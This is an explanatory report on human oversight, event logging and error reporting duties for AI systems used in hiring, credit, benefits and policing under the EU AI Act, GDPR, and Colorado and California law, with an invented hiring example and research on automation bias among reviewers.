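# Human oversight, event logging and error reporting for AI systems that affect civil rights

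## What are these three safeguards, and which AI systems need them?

Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers, public agencies and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make decisions about people. Human oversight, event logging and error reporting are safeguards that operate while such a system is in use. Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, correct and stop the system. Event logging means that the system automatically records its inputs, outputs, versions and human interventions, with times. Error reporting lets the people who use the system, and the people it affects, report failures to someone who can fix it. Laws now require some or all of these safeguards for the systems that most affect people's rights. Colorado's and California's rules start on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules for its list of sensitive uses start on 2 December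 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

### How a score becomes a refusal

An AI system seldom refuses anyone a job outright. More often it produces a number, a rank or a label, and someone acts on it. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on the EU's AI Act, describes a recruitment tool that compares CVs with a job description or with past hiring data. Recruiters receive scores, a list of the top five candidates, or labels such as "low fit". They may override any of it, but they start from the ranking, and an applicant near the bottom may never get a look. Another tool on the same page checks applicants' backgrounds, and its "high risk" flag can push people out before a caseworker opens the file, even though human review is formally part of the process. (The Commission made these examples up to explain the law. They are not real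 cases.)

Other fields are similar. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes one system that recommends whether a case handler should grant unemployment benefit and another that flags benefit claims that look irregular. The flag alone can lead to delay or suspension. A credit agency's score can reach a mortgage lender or landlord who had no part in producing it. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page notes that police use can lead to surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty.

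Each of these cases involves three parties. The provider builds the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer uses it to make decisions about people. The affected person is the applicant, tenant, patient, claimant or suspect, who usually has no dealings with the provider. An employer that builds its own screening tool can be both provider and deployer. Both terms are defined in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, while Colorado's law uses "developer" instead of "provider".

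### Civil rights, fundamental rights and two kinds of discrimination

Americans use "civil rights" mostly for protection against unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex or disability. The central statute is the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VII covers employment. The European term "fundamental rights" takes in more. For public benefits, the AI Act's preamble, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, mentions social protection, human dignity and an effective remedy alongside non-discrimination. So a system that wrongly cut off benefits for claimants of every background alike could breach fundamental rights in Europe, while an American claimant would have no discrimination case. (A due-process claim might still be open, and many American lawyers would count that as a civil right too.)

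Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a recruiter throws out applications from women. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and it generally depends on intent. Disparate impact, which Europeans call indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* in 1971. According to Sedler's *Antidiscrimination Legislation (Update 2b)*, that ruling meant a practice with such an impact violated Title VII unless the employer could justify it by business necessity. In court, the applicant usually begins by showing a significant statistical disparity, and the employer must then prove that the practice is necessary for a valid purpose. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a different practice that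 would serve the purpose with less discriminatory effect.

AI easily produces disparate impact because nobody has to intend it. Amazon's recruitment algorithm learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés that suggested the applicant was a woman. No single file reveals a pattern like that, so someone needs records to count outcomes across many applicants.

Federal agencies in the US have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule. An executive order directed them in April 2025 to stop relying on it (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old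 hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These changes do not repeal the statutes that allow disparate-impact claims, which include Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act (H2O open casebook platform). The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause does not allow such claims, so someone suing a police force under it has to show intent.

### A hiring example

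To compare the safeguards, suppose an employer buys a system that screens 10,000 job applications a year from two groups of applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| System advances | 3,100 | 900 | 4,000 |
| System recommends rejecting | 3,900 | 2,100 | 6,000 |

The system wrongly rejects 600 of the 6,000 applicants in the bottom row. These 600 meet the requirements of the job, and a recruiter with complete and correct information would have advanced them. The figures are invented for illustration, and a real system's error rate could be much higher or lower.

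This employer has two problems that are easy to confuse. One is the 600 individual mistakes, and the other is the gap between the groups, since the system advances about 44% of group A and 30% of group B. (US practice expresses such a gap as an adverse-impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often.) Correcting the 600 mistakes could close or widen the gap, depending on which group they fall in. Nobody knows beforehand which 600 files contain the mistakes, because all 6,000 carry the same recommendation.

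### What each safeguard is for

Human oversight is supposed to catch the cases an AI system gets wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is much harder to achieve than getting a signature on a form. In the example, a recruiter reads a rejected applicant's file, disagrees with the system and invites the applicant to interview. This departure from the system's output is called an override, and it can happen before or after the rejection letter goes out. It helps that one applicant, but the system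 will keep making the same mistake unless the recruiter tells someone about it.

A log lets an investigator reconstruct a decision afterwards, though someone still has to correct any error. Suppose the system misread a date on one CV and concluded that the applicant had been out of work for five years. If the log holds the input, the score and the software version, the investigator can find the fault and then look for everyone else whose dates the system misread. The AI Act requires records for traceability, compliance checks and monitoring of systems in use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 71* text. In practice, logs tend to record technical events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is too little where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear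 roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised.

Error reporting means passing word of a mistake to someone who can fix its cause. A recruiter who notices the misread dates tells the employer's technical staff, who tell the provider, who corrects the software for every customer. Applicants can report errors too, if they know that a system played a part and have somewhere to complain. In the EU, providers also report "serious incidents" to public authorities. The definition, in the European Commission's text, covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring system can in principle fall into the same legal category as a fatal malfunction.

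### Where the person stands

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must act on each case before the decision takes effect, though the term is often used loosely for any arrangement that involves a person. The AI Act requires something close to the strict version for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive that for police, migration, asylum and border work. Reviewing all 6,000 rejections in the hiring example would take 500 hours a year at five minutes a file. At thirty seconds a file it would take 50 hours, but a reviewer may not learn much from a CV in that time.

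A person can instead monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, while its decisions take effect without anyone's approval. A monitor might notice that rejections jumped after a software update, and pause the screening. Monitors see patterns that a case-by-case reviewer would miss, such as a widening gap between groups, but will probably not notice one qualified applicant rejected among thousands.

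Review on appeal begins only when an affected person asks for it. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, for example, gives people the right to ask for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" after an adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced. How many mistakes this can fix depends on who appeals. If one in twenty rejected applicants appealed, and the wrongly rejected were no more likely to appeal than the rest, 30 of the 600 mistakes would reach a reviewer.

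An organisation can combine these arrangements, and one person may fill several roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who overrides the system's reading of a scan and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who can retrain the system.

### Which systems

The AI Act's oversight and logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law (Annex I), which covers products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The second is through a list of sensitive purposes, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* sets out in full. Colorado's statute instead uses a list of "covered domains", which overlaps a good deal with the Annex III list.

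| Field | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements | Employment, but not advertising |
| Credit | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except fraud detection | Financial and lending services |
| Housing | Social housing, as a public benefit; no entry for private renting | Lease or purchase of homes |
| Public benefits | Granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming | Eligibility and renewal |
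| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover | Underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims |
| Health care | Eligibility for public services, emergency triage; medical devices through the product route | Health-care services |
| Policing | Several uses, among them reoffending risk and reliability of evidence | No entry |

These differences affect tenants and patients. The European list does not separately list private landlords' screening tools, although the European Commission treats a credit score as high-risk when it decides access to housing. The Commission puts software that handles health-insurance claims outside the insurance entry, while Colorado's law expressly includes claims adjudication. Colorado exempts fraud-prevention technology, so its law may not cover a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims, even though Europe classifies such a tool as high-risk.

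A system in a listed field is covered only if it also matters to the outcome. In Colorado, its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for instance by scoring or ranking. On the same principle, the Commission treats a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular care application as high-risk, but exempts one that only looks up the applicant's age, because that is a narrow procedural task. Having a person make the final decision does not exempt a system. In the Commission's recruitment example, the tool is high-risk even though recruiters have full discretion to override its ranking.

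### Why the duties continue after release, and start before it

Before selling a system, a provider tests it on the data it has and for the uses it expects. But a hospital, for example, might buy a hiring tool that was tested on warehouse applicants and use it to assess career paths the tool has never processed. Even if the use stays the same, performance can decay as new data becomes less like the training data, a problem known as model drift. Providers also issue updates, and a new version may score the same CV differently. Some systems continue to learn in use. The AI Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this as one reason for post-market monitoring, in which the provider continues to collect and analyse data on how its system performs.

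The way people use a system also changes over time. A recruiter who reads every file in January may only skim them by June, particularly if the system is usually right and the queue is long. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, and testing the software alone would not detect it.

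Oversight and logging happen after release, but the provider has to design for them earlier. A deployer can rarely add a stop button or an explanation of a score to a finished product it did not build. Article 14 on the European Commission's site therefore requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system before sale, to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or to do both. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. If the software did not store its version number with each score, it may be impossible to establish which version produced a rejection that an applicant challenges two years later.

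## What must a human overseer be able to do under the law, and from when?

The AI Act divides human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose those people and give them what they need. A provider can therefore comply fully even if its customers' staff never change an output. The Colorado and California rules are much less about how the software works than about what the reviewer knew, looked at and had the power to change.

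### The abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less than a complicated one. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. A recruiter overseeing the hiring tool in the earlier example would need to know, for instance, that it handles career breaks badly. The recruiter would also need a display that shows a sudden jump in rejections, because nobody can see that by looking at individual files.

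The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where the system recommends and a person decides. This is an odd requirement to place on a provider, because awareness depends on the overseer, and the Act does not explain how a provider should produce it. A warning in the manual might be enough. On a stricter reading, the provider would have to design the system to reduce the bias, for instance by hiding a candidate's score until the recruiter has read the CV.

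The overseer must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A job applicant's score of 62, for example, could be a probability, a rank among this week's applicants or a point on the provider's own scale. A recruiter who mistakes one for another will misjudge many borderline applicants.

The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", or decide not to use the system. If the hiring tool emails its rejections overnight and then locks the files, a recruiter who opens a file the next morning can disagree with the rejection but cannot reverse it. That design probably fails this requirement.

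Lastly, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This wording fits a factory robot better than a system that calculates benefits. If an agency halts a benefits system, a safe state presumably means that existing payments continue while staff look for the fault, since cutting them off could do more harm than the original error.

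### Two people for a face match

The two people who must confirm a match in remote biometric identification need competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and they may work for the same organisation or different ones. Under the preamble, an automatic entry in the system's log is a sufficient record of the two checks. The Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, although the requirement to confirm the match "separately" suggests that the second person should examine the images independently.

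The check does not apply to one-to-one verification, such as a passport gate that confirms a traveller is the person in the passport. EU or national law can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most likely users of remote identification, so the waiver could remove the second check in many cases where a false match leads to an arrest.

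### The people a deployer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature for every override arguably lacks authority. "Support" is a vaguer term that could include enough time to read a file, but the Act sets no caseload limit and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

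This duty is stricter than the Act's general rule on staff training, which lawmakers weakened in July 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The wording of Article 26(2) did not change. An employer could therefore satisfy Article 4 with an optional online course and still breach Article 26 by putting an untrained recruiter in charge of the hiring tool.

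More detail should come from the Commission, which has to publish guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems. Under the July amendments, those guidelines must also cover Article 26.

### The European timetable

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons.

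| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems, such as hiring, credit and policing tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | Older AI components of the EU's large border, visa and criminal-records databases must comply |

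Systems already on the market before the relevant start date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, so a single early sale exempts every later copy. If a provider sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it could sell the same tool to hundreds of employers in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so those employers would apparently have no duty under Article 26 either.

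A benefits agency with an old system must comply by August 2030, but a private lender with a system of the same age has no deadline. Many exemptions may not last long, because providers of machine-learning products tend to retrain and update them often. But the Act doesn't list which updates count as significant. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave bias in place, because a provider that redesigns its tool to remove bias could become subject to the whole Act, while a competitor that doesn't stays exempt.

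The regulation also narrows the Annex I route. Machinery now falls almost entirely under its own safety law, and the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For medical devices and other products that remain on the Annex I route, the Commission may limit Article 14 and several neighbouring articles where product law already gives equal protection. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

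### Monitoring and incident reports before December 2027

The regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not postpone Chapter IX, which covers post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. On the face of it, providers have had to monitor their hiring tools and report incidents since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

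That seems unworkable, because both duties concern "high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, which determines which systems those are, is in the postponed part. The exemption for older systems supports the same conclusion, because it exempts them from nearly the whole Act, not only Chapter III. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 will fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. The Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, 2 September 2027, also makes more sense if the plans are not needed until that winter.

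So the monitoring and incident duties are probably in force with almost nothing to apply to. A regulator could argue the opposite, since lawmakers had every opportunity to postpone Chapter IX by name. An affected person would still be unwise to count on a provider's incident report before December 2027. (Makers of medical devices have to report serious incidents anyway, under the EU's separate medical device rules.)

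### Does adding a human take a system off the list?

The European Commission takes the view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, that having a human decision-maker does not exempt a system from the high-risk category. Finn (2026), in *EU AI Act*, explains that classification depends on the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer changes neither. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them from the category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft the same way.

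However, it can matter whether a system acts before or after a person decides. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome, including those that only improve work a person has already finished or that check past human decisions for unusual patterns. A tool that flags inconsistencies in a recruiter's past decisions might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because it profiles them and the exemption never covers profiling.

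The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The point about human involvement seems unlikely to change because it follows from the structure of the Act.

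### What counts as a real review

Under data protection law and the laws of the two American states, by contrast, a person's involvement can change which rules apply, so lawmakers and regulators have had to describe what makes a review more than a formality.

| | What the reviewer must do | What a proper review achieves |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Make a real assessment, with authority to change the result | The decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the article's restrictions fall away |
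| California | Understand the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |
| Colorado | Consider primary evidence and not default to the output, with training, authority and information about the system | The deployer has met an affected person's request for review |

#### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

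Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

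The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say such token involvement doesn't count. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

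The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to explain and delete some of her data, but it gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA could argue that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The lender could argue that a human had been involved, but it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

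The ruling shifts the focus to how much a person contributed to the decision, rather than whether they took part. It sets no percentage for "draws strongly", and staff could often agree with the scores because the scores are good. But a lender whose staff follow a low score in practically every case will struggle to show that they are deciding anything.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a separate package on data law. One change would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. Regulation 2026/1744 does not amend Article 22. It amends only the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules.

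#### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has issued rules under the state's consumer privacy law for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

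If the reviewer falls short, the business must tell people about the system before using it, answer questions about how it reached a result, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. One exception is offering an appeal to a human reviewer with power to overturn the decision. An applicant therefore has these rights only if the reviewer fails the test, which is hard for the applicant to check. A business that believes its reviewers pass will send no notice, so the applicant may never learn that it used a system.

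The underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so many systems will be outside the rules. A small landlord with a tenant-scoring tool, for example, is unlikely to be large enough to be covered.

#### Colorado's test

Colorado has the most detailed definition. Under the statute its General Assembly passed, "meaningful human review" requires an individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the review, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. Developers must give deployers instructions for carrying out such a review, but need not disclose source code or other trade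 secrets.

The statute does not define "primary evidence", but it presumably means the CV, payslip or tenancy record itself rather than the system's summary of it. Requiring reviewers to consider this evidence improves on a test that covers only authority and training, because a reviewer who has both can still look only at the score.

The right has gaps in some of the fields Colorado's law covers. Except when they act as employers, most hospitals, doctors and health insurers are exempt from these provisions because they are subject to the federal health privacy law. The Act also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they fall under an older Colorado statute on algorithms and consumer data. Patients and policyholders may therefore get far less from the new right than job applicants and tenants do.

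### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The Colorado statute does not define this limit on the right to review. In the hiring example, if one in twenty of the 6,000 rejected applicants asked for review, the employer would have 300 requests a year. Reviewing them would take 25 hours at five minutes a file, or 100 hours at twenty minutes, which few employers could call unreasonable. A small firm, or one where nearly every rejected applicant asked for review, could more plausibly argue that the work was unreasonable.

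In August 2026, the Colorado attorney general's office released draft rules that it said were meant to clarify when review is "meaningful" and which factors bear on commercial reasonableness (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft presumed that a deployer must provide review when the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. An eviction might qualify, but a rejected job application often would not.

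The August draft also set stricter limits than the statute on who may review a decision. The law firm Seyfarth reports that, where feasible, the reviewer had to be independent of the original decision-maker and not their subordinate, and had to be able to work without the system's help. The statute does not stop recruiters from reviewing their own decisions.

### Colorado's rulemaking

The Colorado Attorney General's office filed its first full proposal on 11 August, issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The final rules may not include details that appear only in the August or October drafts.

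Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups objected at the hearing to the short compliance period and to conflicts with existing laws. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

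The other complaint was about when the state would presume that a system had influenced a decision. Colorado's law applies only when a system's output materially influences a decision, and a deployer could deny this by pointing to its human reviewers. Under the October draft, the state would presume influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter who reads the whole file and happens to agree with the system would look the same as one who copied its answer, so employers would have less reason to pay for careful recruiters.

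This objection has some merit, because agreement alone proves very little. But the draft let deployers rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. The consequences for a deployer that fails to rebut it are also fairly light, mainly a notice, an explanation and a chance of review. The presumption puts the burden on the deployer because it can see how its recruiters work.

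The final version seems to have kept the idea. Under the adopted Rule 6.2, as Staney quotes it, the state presumes influence when a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney doesn't mention any requirement that the outcome match the score. In Staney's view, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree in order to rebut the presumption.

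Crenshaw also considered the draft's human-review rule too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, so the attorney general could not have dropped those requirements from the rule.

Civil-society groups, by contrast, urged stronger rules. They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a more specific request, which appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill wanted deployers to record what reviewers considered and to give people reasons specific enough to challenge. Without such records, an outsider would find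 it very hard to tell whether a reviewer had simply accepted the system's output.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado right. A rejected applicant cannot sue over a sham review but can still bring existing discrimination claims. If a violation can be fixed, the deployer gets notice and 60 days to fix it before any court action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Act would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that staffing, the department will not examine most deployers' reviews unless someone complains.

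A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI has added some confusion. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that xAI had sued over the predecessor law in April 2026 and that enforcement was suspended. The legislature replaced that law in May, before it took effect, so the suit challenged provisions that Colorado no longer has. Mills does not explain how a suspension would carry over to the new Act. Zweifel-Keegan in late November and Staney in December both treat 1 January 2027 as the start date, and deployers would take a considerable risk by planning for any other date.

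### Federal agencies and memo M-25-21

The United States has no equivalent federal statute for private companies. The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 for federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. A system that helps an agency decide on disability benefits would normally qualify.

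The memo required agencies to train the people who operate these systems and to arrange human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, the system also needed a fail-safe to limit serious harm. Where appropriate, agencies had to give people affected by an AI-enabled decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, and they could use an existing appeals process. They also had to seek feedback from users and the public.

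Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a specific system, for instance if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers and inventories of their AI uses, which are the main way for outsiders to check compliance. These documents can show that an agency has an appeals process, but they reveal much less about whether the official hearing an appeal examines the file.

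The memo is also weaker than a statute for the person affected. It instructs agencies, and the White House can rewrite or withdraw it without Congress. A claimant who gets a sham review would usually have to rely on the law of the benefit programme or on constitutional due process.

### A recruiter who confirms rejections in bulk

Suppose the employer in the example shows a recruiter the 6,000 recommended rejections as a list of names and scores. The recruiter selects 200 at a time and clicks "confirm". Thirty clicks confirm a year's rejections, including the 600 mistaken ones, yet the employer says that a human makes every hiring decision.

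Once the AI Act's duties apply, the provider may have done nothing wrong, because its software let the recruiter open any file and override any score. Its "confirm all" button, however, is hard to reconcile with the requirement on automation bias. The employer is at greater legal risk. If the recruiter lacks training or time to read files, the employer has arguably failed to provide competence or support under Article 26(2). The employer would also be in breach if the provider's instructions required the recruiter to open each file, because deployers must follow those instructions. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) expressly requires anyone to open a rejected applicant's file, and a trained recruiter with plenty of time could still click "confirm all".

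The case against the employer is stronger under the GDPR. The recruiter has authority but assesses nothing, so the decisions are in substance solely automated. If the scores come from an outside company, that company's scoring would probably also be an automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. The rejections could still be lawful. The data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to automate the first sift. This employer would have to show that 6,000 rejections a year create the same need, and then offer human intervention to applicants who want it.

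In California, the recruiter fails the second condition because they did not analyse the scores or anything else. The automated-decision rules therefore apply to the employer, if it is large enough for the privacy law to cover it. The employer must give applicants notice and information. It must also offer an opt-out or appeal, unless it qualifies for one of the exceptions for hiring tools.

Colorado does not forbid the thirty clicks either. According to Staney's account of the final rules, the state will presume that the scores influenced the outcome because the recruiter saw them, and the employer has no evidence to rebut that presumption. The employer must send each rejected applicant a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft included a sample notice to an employee stating that two human reviewers had looked at a promotion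 decision, but this employer could not truthfully use such wording because no such review took place.

The breach occurs when an applicant asks for human review and the recruiter responds by clicking "confirm" again. Assuming a proper review was commercially reasonable, that second click fails the statutory test in two ways, because the recruiter has ignored the CV and defaulted to the score. Under Colorado law, an applicant who never asks for review has no right to have a person read the file.

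## How often do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A recruiter who confirms 6,000 rejections 200 at a time finds none of the 600 mistakes among them. The recruiter might find some by reading each file before confirming or overriding the rejection, but few researchers have measured what share of mistakes recruiters catch this way. Repeated studies of doctors have found that they catch from about a fifth to about two-thirds of a system's errors, depending on the task and the doctors' experience.

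### Counting what a reviewer catches

Reviewers look for a few wrong outputs among many right ones, much as airport baggage screeners look for a few dangerous bags. Two numbers describe how well they do this: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and the false-change rate, which is the share of right outputs they wrongly change. Neither means much without the other, since a recruiter who overrode every rejection would correct all the wrong ones but also reverse all the right ones.

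Suppose the recruiter catches 40% of the 600 wrong rejections and changes 5% of the 5,400 right ones. The recruiter then makes 240 correct overrides and 270 mistaken ones, and 360 qualified applicants stay rejected. More than half of the overrides are mistakes, even though the recruiter changes only 5% of the right rejections, because there are nine right rejections for every wrong one.

The total number of wrong decisions rises from 600 to 630. The employer could still reasonably want the review, because interviewing an unsuitable applicant takes about an hour, while a qualified applicant who never gets an interview may miss out on a job.

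The same sum works for any system. If a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer has catch rate *c* and false-change rate *f*, review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

When 10% of the system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce only if their catch rate is more than nine times their false-change rate. This recruiter's is eight times. As the system gets more accurate, it becomes harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. If the provider improved the system until only 1% of its rejections were wrong, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the false-change rate, and the same recruiter would make 24 correct overrides and 297 mistaken ones.

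Organisations that publish figures on review mostly publish the override rate, which counts both correct and mistaken overrides. In the example, the rate is 8.5% (510 of 6,000), but reviewers whose overrides are mostly correct and reviewers whose overrides are mostly mistaken could both produce it.

| Reviewer | Wrong rejections caught | Right rejections changed | Override rate | Wrong rejections left |
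|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter above | 240 | 270 | 8.5% | 360 |
| An excellent reviewer | 510 | 0 | 8.5% | 90 |
| Someone who picks 510 files at random | about 51 | about 459 | 8.5% | about 549 |

Only someone who knows the right answers can fill in the middle columns. Employers usually don't know them, but experimenters do because they use cases with a confirmed answer or plant the errors themselves.

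### Why people follow a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission), or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the examples of pilots who rely on automatic cues instead of looking for information themselves, and of patients who undergo unnecessary invasive tests.

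Reviewers miss mistakes partly because they come to trust a system that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly in the same two cases.

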